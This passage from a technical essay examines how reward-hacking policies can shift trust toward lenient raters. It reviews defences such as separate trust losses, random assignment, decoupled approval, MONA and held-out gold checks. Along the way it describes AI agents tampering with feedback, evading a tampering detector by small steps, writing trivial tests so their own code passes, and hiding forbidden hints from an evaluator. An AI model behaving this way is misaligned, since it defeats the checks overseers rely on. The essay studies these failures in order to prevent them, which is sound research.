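The planted leniency must be weak enough that honest work still earns more reward than cheating when the raters have equal weights. Otherwise the policy would learn to cheat in the first row too, and the experiment would show only ordinary reward hacking. The leniency must also vary between outputs, because *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that GRPO cancels a constant score. The policy should start with a low but measurable rate of shortcuts, so that the runs don't depend on it finding one by luck.

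True quality should be measured with program tests hidden from both the raters and the trust rule. Another AI judge would be a poor substitute, because policies can learn to fool it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with a separate gold-standard judge, partly by learning to produce adversarial outputs. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, which relies on an AI judge.

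The researchers would repeat all four conditions with several random seeds, and in each run they would record every rater's weight and its separate scores for honest work and shortcuts. If the planted rater gained no weight in the second row, the arithmetic of the drift would leave out something about real training. If it gained weight and the policy still did honest work, the drift would be real but harmless at that level of leniency. Further runs could replace the raters' rewards with the training loss that LASeR uses, to test whether a method already in use would also come to favour the planted rater.

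## Separating trust estimation from the policy

In the three-rater example, the policy's work affects the trust weights, and the weights affect what the policy learns next. Developers can try to break this loop by estimating trust in a way that the policy cannot influence. The policy can reach the weights through the objective, the data and the selection of raters, and each of these links needs its own cut:

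| Link | How the policy reaches the weights | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Training adjusts the weights to raise the same reward that the policy maximises | A separate loss for trust, with no gradient from the policy's reward |
| Data | The agent's own outputs supply the evidence about its raters | Outputs from a frozen reference policy, or a fixed set of items |
| Selection | The agent decides who rates it | Random assignment |

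### A separate loss for trust

The objective link is at its most direct when developers treat the trust weights as extra parameters and train them together with the policy. If the weights come from a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, the gradient of the combined reward with respect to rater *m*'s parameter is

$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \theta_m}=w_m\,\big(r^{(m)}-\hat r\big)$$

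Any rater who scores above the weighted average therefore gains trust. With equal weights and the half-and-half policy, the gradient is about +0.106 for C, the lenient rater, and −0.053 for each of A and B.

To separate trust estimation from the policy, developers hold the trust weights constant while the policy trains, and train the weights on a loss that excludes the policy's reward. Blocking the gradient alone is not enough, because the Hedge rule that moved trust to C received no gradient from the policy, but its loss was the negative of the reward. The trust loss needs a different target, such as a known correct score. If the correct score for the shortcut is 0.10, C's squared error on it is 0.72 and A's is 0.01.

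The joint estimation methods described earlier meet this condition because they fit the raters' choices without using the agent's reward. They can still overestimate the reliability of lenient raters when those raters are the majority. LASeR doesn't meet the condition, since its bandit picks reward models based on the language model's training loss.

### Outputs that the policy did not produce

Even if developers estimate trust with a separate loss, the policy still affects the estimate because it produces the outputs that raters judge. With three lenient raters and two strict ones, joint estimation gave the strict raters an accuracy of 61% when shortcuts made up a fifth of the work, and about 45% when they made up half. If developers estimate trust only on outputs from a frozen copy of the early policy, the estimate stays at 61% even if the policy later takes more shortcuts. That is still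 far below the strict raters' true accuracy of 93%.

The same separation helps in the variant where C gives honest work a score of only 0.40. When the agent always took the shortcut, C reached 99.8% of the weight after 100 rounds. If the raters instead score a frozen policy that does only honest work, C falls to 3.5% in the same number of rounds. The current policy's work doesn't affect this estimate, so the agent can't rig it by changing what work it does.

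In the main example, however, C also scores honest work higher than the other raters do. A reward-based rule would therefore favour C even on frozen, entirely honest outputs, so developers have to cut the objective link as well.

### Random assignment of raters

An agent that can send all its work to C earns 0.95 for the shortcut and 0.90 for honest work. If a random draw picks one of the three raters, the expected reward is 0.483 for the shortcut and 0.733 for honest work, so honest work earns more. Random assignment also gives every rater a similar mix of work, so no rater looks generous merely because they received better outputs.

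Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used such a design for their human raters in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They shuffled essays from many editing sessions, randomly assigned three annotators to each essay, and made sure no annotator saw two versions from the same session.

The draw has to come after the agent submits its work, because an agent that knows its rater in advance can tailor the work to them. The agent also must not be able to resubmit the same work for a new random draw and keep its best score. With six submissions, the chance of reaching C at least once would exceed 8/9, and the shortcut would again earn more than honest work.

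Random assignment is hard to apply to ordinary product feedback because users rate their own conversations. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to recognise the users who would reward harmful answers, even though it didn't choose its users.

### Scoring plans by today's weights

These cuts concern how developers estimate trust. Current-reward-function optimisation instead changes how the agent plans. The agent judges all future situations by the reward function it has now, even if it expects that function to change, so it has nothing to gain from changing the weights. Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Schmidhuber, who needed it for a hypothetical agent that could rewrite its own code.

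With trust weights, an ordinary agent planning at time *k* adds up future rewards using the weights that will apply at each later time. A current-reward agent uses today's weights throughout:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t>k}\sum_m w_m(t)\,r_t^{(m)} \qquad\quad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{t>k}\sum_m w_m(k)\,r_t^{(m)}$$

In each round, the agent would go through these steps:

1. Read the current trust weights.
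2. Simulate several plans and predict each rater's scores for the resulting work.
3. Combine all the predicted scores using the current weights, including scores from rounds when the weights will have changed.
4. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
5. Let the trust rule update the weights, then start again with the new ones.

In the variant where C gives honest work 0.40, an ordinary agent scores 100 rounds of shortcuts at 83.8 and 100 rounds of honest work at 62.5. A current-reward agent starting from equal weights scores them at 48.3 and 56.7. The shortcuts would still move trust to C, but this agent doesn't count that shift when it scores the plan, so it does honest work.

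When the agent's trust weights change, its later choices change too, and designers have to decide whether the agent should take this into account when it plans. Everitt and Hutter compare the two options in a gridworld where the agent's initial reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later choices avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper, so it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. For trust weights, ignoring future changes is safer if developers expect to correct the weights, while anticipating them protects good weights from accidental changes.

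Everitt and Hutter's result for the second design depends on two assumptions. The reward for a situation must not depend on later versions of the reward function, and the reward function must not directly affect the world. Trust weights could break the second assumption if annotators can see their own weights. An annotator whose weight has fallen might start marking more generously, and the agent would then have a reason to influence that weight.

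Current-reward optimisation removes the incentive to tamper, but it doesn't stop the drift. The trust rule still runs in step 5, and the agent accepts the new weights at the start of the next round.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a working filter for training data. When the agent's reward model didn't predict the reward of a new experience, the method simulates a short stretch of training with that experience and another without it. It then scores both policies by the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

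The filter was tested in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a deliberately added flaw that let agents earn unintended reward. Agents trained with the filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the flaws. The method needs some initial data without reward hacking. In one gridworld, 300 training steps on such data were enough for every run to succeed, but without any, the method did no better than ordinary training. On the robot tasks, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

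A similar filter for trust updates would train a policy under the proposed weights, score it under the current ones, and reject the update if the score fell. This filter could miss gradual drift. Between rounds 58 and 59 of the three-rater example, the best policy changes from honest work to shortcuts, but under the round-58 weights the new policy scores less than 0.001 below the old one. If noise hides this difference, the shortcut already scores higher under the next set of weights, and the filter will approve further shifts. Under the original equal weights, the new policy scores 0.25 lower than the old one. Opryshko and colleagues found a related weakness in their own setting, where comparing policies before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking.

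Judging by an old standard has its own risks. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that optimising a person's initial preferences can lock them in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a user who currently endorses unhealthy thoughts, and keeps encouraging thoughts he might otherwise have come to question. Periodic retraining may not help, because a person the system has influenced may express the same preference again. Re-estimating trust from raters whose standards the agent has already shifted would have the same problem.

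### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other, called the query. Training adjusts only the query's probability. The supervisor is supposed to consider long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards.

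Suppose the executed action *a* tampers with the feedback and adds an offset *c* to whatever approval *δ* the supervisor gives. The expected policy update for the query *k* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The expectation splits this way because the offset depends on *a*, which is independent of *k*. The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so tampering has no effect on average. In ordinary training, *a* and *k* are the same action, so an action that inflates its own feedback becomes more likely.

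The proof requires the offset to be the same for every possible query, and a shift in trust breaks this condition. If all the weight moves from the equal split to C, the score for honest work rises by 0.167 and the score for the shortcut by 0.467. The shared 0.167 cancels, but the remaining 0.30 puts the shortcut ahead. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge an exception for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. A shortcut that increases trust in a rater who likes shortcuts fits this description.

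Uesato and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The environment stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
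| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The agent with the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. These results are averages of only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test mistaken or lenient supervisors.

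*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval to language models. In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward by passing them. The model therefore influenced the standard for its own work, much like an agent that chooses its raters. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. MONA gave each step credit only for its own reward, so the test-writing step gained nothing when the code later passed them. The MONA models earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

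Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as sycophancy. An agent can still gain by misleading the supervisor about its current action. The approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Trust weights learned from reward would create this dependence, because the outcomes of earlier actions would determine whose approval counts.

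### When the author and the judge share a model

Even with random assignment, a judge may share too much with the policy to be independent. Pan and colleagues studied this without training the model. One copy of a language model edited college application essays, and another copy scored them and gave advice. The researchers ran five rounds of editing on 23 essays, under four settings for how much of the earlier dialogue each copy could see.

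In Pan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, the judge's essay scores rose well above the human annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the dialogue gave scores close to the humans'. The gap between the judge's and humans' scores was clear when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they could see different numbers. The gap was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one, but the number of rounds mattered less than whether both saw the same number. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, both copies of GPT-3.5, made the same mistakes about what the rubric meant.

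GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores kept rising in the later rounds. Both models are now old. Pan and colleagues didn't test an author and judge built on different models, so the experiment supports giving the judge a fresh context more clearly than giving it a different model.

Newer work on self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own answers, is relevant to the choice of model. A judge might be right that its own answers are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with reference judgements of quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of related models and most criteria.

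Removing the author's name doesn't stop judges from preferring their own work. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they tried to remove the differences in style more completely. They conclude that judges can recognise their own work on several levels of meaning.

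A judge that adds a fixed bonus to everything its own model writes is uniformly lenient towards that model, so it gains extra trust under a rule based on raw reward. Estimating trust on outputs from an unrelated model would remove this advantage, but using a frozen copy of the policy probably would not, because the judge is related to that copy too.

Developers can also separate advice from scoring. In *DeepInnovator* (2026), a method for training research agents, one model suggests improvements and another judges whether the revised work is better. According to the paper, this blocks common forms of reward hacking because the agent gets no reward for echoing the advice. But the agent can still learn what the scoring model overrates.

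### Where the cuts fall short

A policy can still exploit a lenient rater after developers freeze the rater weights. In the three-rater example, freezing the weights while they are equal gives some protection. C scores honest work at 0.90 and can score a new shortcut at most 0.10 higher, so the shortcut earns more than honest work only if A and B together mark it down by less than 0.10. If developers freeze the weights after 75 rounds, when C has 95% of the weight, the existing shortcut already earns more than honest work.

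Experiments with other frozen evaluators show the same weakness. When Opryshko and colleagues removed their filter and trained agents on a frozen reward model, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. However, performance collapsed where the model had errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above the achievable maximum while true performance fell.

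Farquhar and colleagues tried a frozen evaluator in a task where an agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. The evaluator then made the loan decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the evaluator used the hint.

Reference outputs can reveal leniency only towards shortcuts they contain. If the reference policy takes a particular shortcut 1% of the time, a sample of 200 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no examples. If the policy develops the shortcut later, the sample can't contain it. Developers can add recent outputs from the current policy, but this partly restores the link between the policy and the data used to estimate trust.

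Developers can also restore the link between reward and trust by re-tuning the weights by hand. Suppose reward stops rising, and a team tries several sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average reward. In the three-rater example, any shift towards C raises the average, so the team will choose the set that favours C most. If each adjustment doubles C's odds against the other two raters combined, four adjustments take C from a third of the weight to 8/9, where the shortcut earns as much as honest work. This can happen even if the training code still has a separate loss, frozen outputs and random assignment.

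No published study appears to measure how often this happens. Uesato and colleagues make the related point that it is harder to tell what an automated system optimises when several optimisers work on different timescales towards different metrics. A team that adjusts the raters' weights every few weeks is a slow optimiser of this kind. To keep trust estimation separate from the policy, the team would have to base the weights on evidence of the raters' accuracy, not on the agent's reward.

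## Held-out gold checks

A team can measure how accurate its raters are by testing them on items whose correct scores it already knows. These items are called gold checks, and the audit rate is the share of interactions for which one is available. The team has to hold out the answers so that neither the raters nor the policy can learn them in advance.

Epistemic Source Alignment, the method that Ghasemi and Crowley propose, turns gold checks into trust weights. At each step there is a fixed chance that the agent looks up the correct score *z* for what it has just done. It compares *z* with every rater's score and shrinks each weight according to the error:

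$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\, e^{-\eta\,|r^{(m)}-z|}$$

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Ghasemi and Crowley call the known scores axioms. They have in mind hard safety limits, physical constants and logical facts, which are much easier to verify than an output's overall quality.

The rule has the same form as the one that moved trust to the lenient rater, but the exponent now contains the rater's error, measured against an outside fact, instead of the reward the rater gave, so a rater gains no trust by being generous. In the three-rater example, if the correct score for the shortcut is 0.10, six checks on shortcuts at a rate of 0.5 would make honest work earn more reward than the shortcut again, even after lenient rater C had reached 98% of the weight. The rule also penalises a uniformly lenient rater, whose offset would have done no harm.

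Ghasemi and Crowley prove a bound on how fast the trust moves. Suppose every biased rater's average error exceeds every truthful rater's by at least a margin *γ*. After *n* checks, the total weight of the biased raters is at most

$$W_{\text{bias}}(n)\le\frac{M_{\text{bias}}}{M_{\text{true}}}\;e^{-\eta\gamma n}$$

where the fraction is the number of biased raters divided by the number of truthful ones. With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, a rate of 0.5 and a margin of 1, the bound falls to 1% after 12 checks, which takes about 120 steps at an audit rate of 10%. A biased majority only raises the starting value. But if the biased raters do as well on the gold checks as the truthful ones, the margin is zero and the bound promises nothing.

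### Tests with 80% biased raters

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in three simulations, each with 80% of the raters biased. In the first, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a goal worth 20 and has to avoid four squares of lava, worth −50 each. Another square holds candy, which has no real value. The biased raters score the candy at +10 and the lava at only −1. Agents trained on the raters' average or median score went for the candy. The agent with gold checks recovered the intended policy.

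The gold check in this simulation covers only the lava. When the agent steps into lava and a check is available, the biased raters are wrong by 49 points. At a rate of 0.5, one such check divides their weight relative to the truthful raters by about 44 billion. But the false reward that misleads the agent is on the candy square, and the method works because the same raters are wrong about both squares. A majority that scored lava correctly and overrated only the candy would pass every lava check and keep its weight.

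The agent also has to step into the lava before the check can help. At the 10% audit rate used here, it would step in ten times on average before the first check. This is harmless in a simulation, but developers of a real system would want to stage such cases in advance.

The second simulation used Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as it can. The biased raters penalised any movement, and an agent trained on the average score learned to stand still. With gold checks, the robot hopped at a speed of more than 2, about as well as one trained on the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the check in one place as a test of whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but their list of settings gives the true reward itself as the check. If the list is right, the agent saw the true reward on a tenth of its steps, which is much more than a simple spot check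 would provide.

In the third simulation, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and ten raters scored each choice. The simulation measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. With Dawid and Skene's method, which infers raters' reliability from their agreement, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as fast as with plain averaging. With gold checks, regret grew more and more slowly.

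Ghasemi and Crowley also varied the share of biased raters:

- **At 0%**, gold checks cost almost nothing compared with the other methods.
- **At 20%**, Dawid and Skene's method worked very well.
- **At 40%**, it began to lose ground.
- **At 60%**, it collapsed, while the agent with gold checks still did well.
- **At 100%**, every method failed.

For the last case, Ghasemi and Crowley write that all the trust weights fall to zero. But the published algorithm rescales them to sum to 1 after every check, so it could only move trust to whichever biased rater made the smallest errors.

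### How much bias can hide in the noise

A gold check can be noisy too. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if its errors average to zero and have a typical size *σ*, a rater whose bias exceeds 2*σ* will lose trust relative to the truthful raters, because its average error against the check is at least its bias minus *σ*, while a truthful rater's is *σ*. They conclude that a rater has to reduce its bias to 2*σ* or less to keep its influence, and that a bias that small does little harm. In a simulation where the biased raters could adapt this way, their bias fell almost to zero.

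Whether a bias of 2*σ* is harmless depends on how far apart the options are. If honest work deserves a score 0.5 higher than a shortcut and *σ* is 0.3, a bias of 0.6 towards the shortcut reverses their order.

The theorem does not cover smaller biases. Suppose the check's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the truthful raters report the exact truth. A rater who overrates everything by 0.5 has an average error of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the truthful raters. At a rate of 0.5, it would take about 94 checks to cut that rater's weight a hundredfold relative to theirs. For a rater who overrates everything by 0.1, it would take about 2,300.

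The problem is worse when truthful raters are inexact, as they usually are. If their scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1, their average error rises to 1.13. A perfectly consistent rater who overrates everything by 0.9 has an average error of only 1.10 and would therefore gain trust. Gold checks scored this way could favour a lenient but consistent AI judge over careful people whose scores vary.

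### Trust that depends on the context

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, consider an evaluator who answers arithmetic questions honestly but agrees with the user about politics. Their second method, CESA-LinUCB, represents the context as a list of numbers and learns how each rater's trust varies with it. In each round, the agent goes through these steps:

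1. Compute a trust value between 0 and 1 for every rater in the current context.
2. Choose the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and collect the raters' scores for it.
3. If a gold check is available, find out whether the action was good, and adjust each rater's trust in similar contexts according to whether its score matched.
4. Update the reward estimate, counting each score in proportion to its rater's trust.

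They prove that with high probability the regret after *T* rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{T\,d_{VC}/p_{\text{aud}}}+d\sqrt{T}\Big)+\epsilon_{\text{tol}}\,T$$

Here *p*ₐᵤ𝒹 is the audit rate, *d* is how many numbers describe the context, and *d*ᵥ𝒸 measures the complexity of the boundary between contexts where a rater is reliable and contexts where it isn't. *Õ* leaves out constants and logarithms. Cutting the audit rate to a quarter doubles the first term. The first two terms grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per round shrinks over time. The last term is the bias that the method allows in a trusted rater, which may keep adding to the agent's loss in every round.

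The simulation had five actions, contexts of 20 numbers and ten raters. Two raters were honest. Three were contextual liars, who told the truth in half of the contexts and inverted the reward in the other half. The other five were yes-men, who gave every action a score of about 1. With equal weights, the yes-men don't change which action looks best, but the contextual liars do wherever they lie, because they outnumber the honest raters three to two.

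Regret kept growing when the agent used the raters' average score, and it grew faster with the median. With CESA-LinUCB, it levelled off near 100. The agent learned to trust the honest raters most, and its trust in the contextual liars varied with the context. Ghasemi and Crowley also describe a baseline that ignores the raters and learns only from the gold checks. Comparing CESA-LinUCB with this baseline would show whether learning whom to trust adds anything to the checks, but they don't discuss the baseline's result.

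The agent failed to learn where each rater was reliable when the audit rate was below about 1%. Performance improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5% and then levelled off, so Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that checking one interaction in 20 is enough. But the number of checks may matter more than the rate. If this test ran for 5,000 rounds, as their test of larger contexts did, a 5% rate means about 250 checks. The required rate might be lower in a longer run, or higher if the pattern of bias is more complicated.

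#### False trust and false distrust

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that the two possible mistakes about a rater affect regret differently. If the agent trusts a biased rater, the bias enters the reward estimate and more data don't remove it, so regret grows in proportion to *T*. If it distrusts an honest rater, it only loses data. Discarding half of the honest scores raises the corresponding term of the regret by about 41%. They therefore recommend a cautious threshold for trust.

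This comparison assumes that the agent gives no weight to biased raters when it distrusts the honest one. Suppose the agent's trust is 0.9 in an honest rater and 0.1 in a biased one, so the biased rater supplies 10% of the estimate. If trust in the honest rater then falls to 0.1, the biased rater supplies half. Wrongly distrusting an honest rater therefore does little harm only while the agent still trusts other honest raters.

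### Why the raters' scores alone are not enough

Gold checks cost money, but in the same paper, Ghasemi and Crowley claim to prove that no way of combining the scores could replace them when honest raters are in the minority. They describe two possible worlds in which the raters give identical scores but different actions are best. An agent that sees only the scores can't tell which world it is in, so it would have to choose badly in at least one of them.

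The conclusion is right, but the construction they print doesn't seem to produce identical scores. If the better of two actions is worth 0.7 and the other 0.3, it gives these average scores for the first and second action:

| | Honest raters | Biased raters |
|---|---|---|
| World 0 (the first action is better) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| World 1 (the second action is better) | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

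In World 1 all the raters agree, while in World 0 the honest minority disagrees with the rest. An agent that knew these were the only possibilities could tell which world it was in by checking whether the raters disagree.

The argument works if the two worlds differ in which camp is honest, as in the earlier example of Ann and Bob. Suppose 20% of the raters always favour the first action and 80% always favour the second, and the small camp is honest in the first world and the large camp in the second. An agent that picks the first action with probability *q* loses an average of 0.4(1 − *q*) per round in the first world and 0.4*q* in the second, so it loses at least 0.2 per round in one of them. This version requires the agent not to know how many raters are honest. If it knew that only 20% were, it could follow the smaller camp.

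An earlier argument holds without even this requirement. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out that when fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the others can form a camp of the same size that rates in the same way but with the items shuffled. Among ten raters, three honest ones might face three who are equally consistent about a false ranking. Knowing that exactly three are honest wouldn't help the agent choose between the two camps, and it would need ratings from someone outside both to do so.

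Steinhardt and colleagues also show why a few outside ratings can be enough. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. If at least 20% of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters that large, and the manager only has to find the one that matches their own judgement. The number of items the manager has to rate therefore doesn't grow with the number of raters, but halving the acceptable loss of quality roughly quadruples that number. The manager's ratings can be noisy, and reliable raters can be stricter or more lenient than the manager as long as they rank the items in about the same order.

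The outside ratings must cover the items on which the camps disagree. If those items make up 2% of interactions and the audit rate is 5%, random checks will cover only about one of them per 1,000 interactions.

### What the gold set contains

CESA-LinUCB's gold checks apply to whatever action the agent has chosen. A yes-man matches the check whenever that action is good, so yes-men look accurate when the agent is skilled. The regret bound assumes that, more often than not, a check correctly shows whether a rater is reliable in that context. This assumption fails for yes-men once most of the agent's actions are good. Even so, trust in the yes-men fell to a low level in the simulation.

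The same problem arises with less extreme raters. Suppose a careful rater accepts 80% of good items and 20% of bad ones, while a lenient rater accepts 98% of good items and 80% of bad ones. Their accuracy on a gold set depends on how many of its items are good:

| Share of good items | Careful rater's accuracy | Lenient rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 77% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 90.2% |

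With 90% good items, the lenient rater looks more accurate even though it accepts four out of five bad ones. The careful rater's mistakes on good items weigh heavily in its score because good items are nine times as common as bad ones.

Real judges show the same pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly these rates would be right 90.7% of the time on this mix, while one that accepted everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the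 smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%), so it would be right only 81.5% of the time. On a set with equal amounts of valid and invalid feedback, it would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 61% for a judge with the 96% and 25% rates.

An unbalanced gold set can therefore lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% violate a safety policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and classified about 85% of all items correctly. The other caught only 57% of the violations but classified about 90% of all items correctly, because it raised fewer false alarms. Collot and colleagues explain that most gold sets are unbalanced because the team doesn't know the labels when it collects the items, and bad outputs may be rare and expensive to find. Averaging a judge's accuracy on good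 items with its accuracy on bad items removes the effect of the proportion of bad items.

#### Checks on an improving policy

If a team audits only what the current policy produces, the gold set becomes less balanced between good and bad work as the policy improves. Suppose the agent applies the exponential rule with a rate of 0.5 to the careful and the lenient rater, and counts each wrong verdict as an error of 1. While half of the policy's outputs are good, the careful rater gains weight, reaching 98% after about 37 checks. Once 90% of the outputs are good, the lenient rater makes fewer errors. After about 76 more checks the two have equal weight again, and the lenient rater continues to gain. The careful rater would start to recover only if bad outputs rose above 23% of the total.

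The team can avoid this by fixing the proportions of good and bad items in the gold set. It can keep bad outputs from earlier versions of the policy, write examples of known shortcuts, and add new kinds of failure as it finds them. It could also keep auditing random outputs but average each rater's errors separately for good and bad items. That removes the effect of the mix, but random outputs include few bad items to learn from.

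Old failures may not represent new ones. Jain and colleagues use a small human-labelled set to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid outputs, and apply these rates to models whose outputs nobody has labelled. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2%. However, they acknowledge that their method makes a strong assumption, that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also estimates a judge's two error rates from human-labelled data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows the rates to vary between kinds of output. While a policy is still in training, raters may make more errors on its current outputs than on the gold set.

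### How many gold items a team needs

The number of bad items usually limits what a team can learn about leniency. Suppose it wants to tell a rater who accepts 20% of bad items from one who accepts 50%. It is willing to fail an acceptable rater 5% of the time and wants to catch an unacceptable one 90% of the time. The usual formula for a one-sided test gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}+1.282\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}}{0.5-0.2}\right)^2\approx 19$$

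The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives 21 bad items for each rater, and the team would fail anyone who accepts eight or more of them. Smaller differences need many more items. For example, it takes about 155 to distinguish a rater who accepts 20% of bad items from one who accepts 30%.

If only 10% of the gold items are bad, the team needs about 190 gold items to get 19 bad ones. At an audit rate of 5%, a rater would have to score about 3,800 outputs to finish the test. If half the gold items were bad, 760 outputs would be enough. To test whether a rater is lenient in a particular subject or towards a particular shortcut, the team needs about 19 bad items for each subject or shortcut, so testing ten of them takes about 190 bad items per rater.

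Rules of thumb from crowdsourcing suggest fewer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports advice to set the number of control questions to the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker with 400 labels would get 20 control questions, again a rate of 5%. If a tenth of the control questions were bad items, only two could be used to detect leniency.

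Small tests also favour lucky raters. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) selects the best few workers from their answers to a small number of gold questions, since a small group of good workers can be more accurate than a large crowd. If 50 raters each accept half of all bad items and the team tests them on only five, one or two will probably reject all five by luck. Acceptable raters can also fail by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once when the team tests more of them. If ten acceptable raters each have a 5% chance of failing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fail.

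### Gold items that raters recognise

A rater who can recognise gold items can be careful with those and lenient with everything else. Suppose a rater recognises and rejects three-quarters of the bad gold items, but accepts 80% of the bad items they don't recognise as gold. Their measured acceptance rate for bad items is then 20%, the same as the careful rater's, and a larger gold set wouldn't reveal the difference. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude attacks on the gold checks from their analysis.

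*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes how crowdsourcing requesters insert control questions at random positions so that workers don't know where they are. Random placement isn't enough if the pool of control questions is small, because workers notice repeated questions and flag them. With 40 gold items and a 5% audit rate, a rater would start to see repeats after about 800 outputs. Some projects never show the same worker a gold item twice, but this limits how much each worker can do.

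Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested whether gold items need to look ordinary. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of AI answers. Some of the gold items were ordinary pairs with a clear answer, while others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". They compared the people who got every gold item right with those who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining questions differed more when the gold items looked ordinary. People who are not paying attention to the task can still notice and follow an explicit instruction.

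Liu and colleagues also analyse annotators who know that a test determines their bonus. With a fixed pass mark, a longer test measures effort more precisely, so an annotator who works well above the mark can safely do less. As gold items are added, the level of effort that is best for the annotator falls towards the pass mark. A longer test therefore improves the company's position much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, drawn from the same distribution as the ordinary ones.

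This advice seems to conflict with balancing the gold set. If the audit rate is 5%, and half of the gold items but only 5% of ordinary outputs are bad, about a third of the bad items a rater sees are gold checks. A rater could learn to suspect that bad items are checks, but it would first have to tell good from bad, which is what the team wants. Differences in format or style are more dangerous because a rater can notice them without assessing the work. A team can avoid these differences by taking both good and bad gold items from real outputs.

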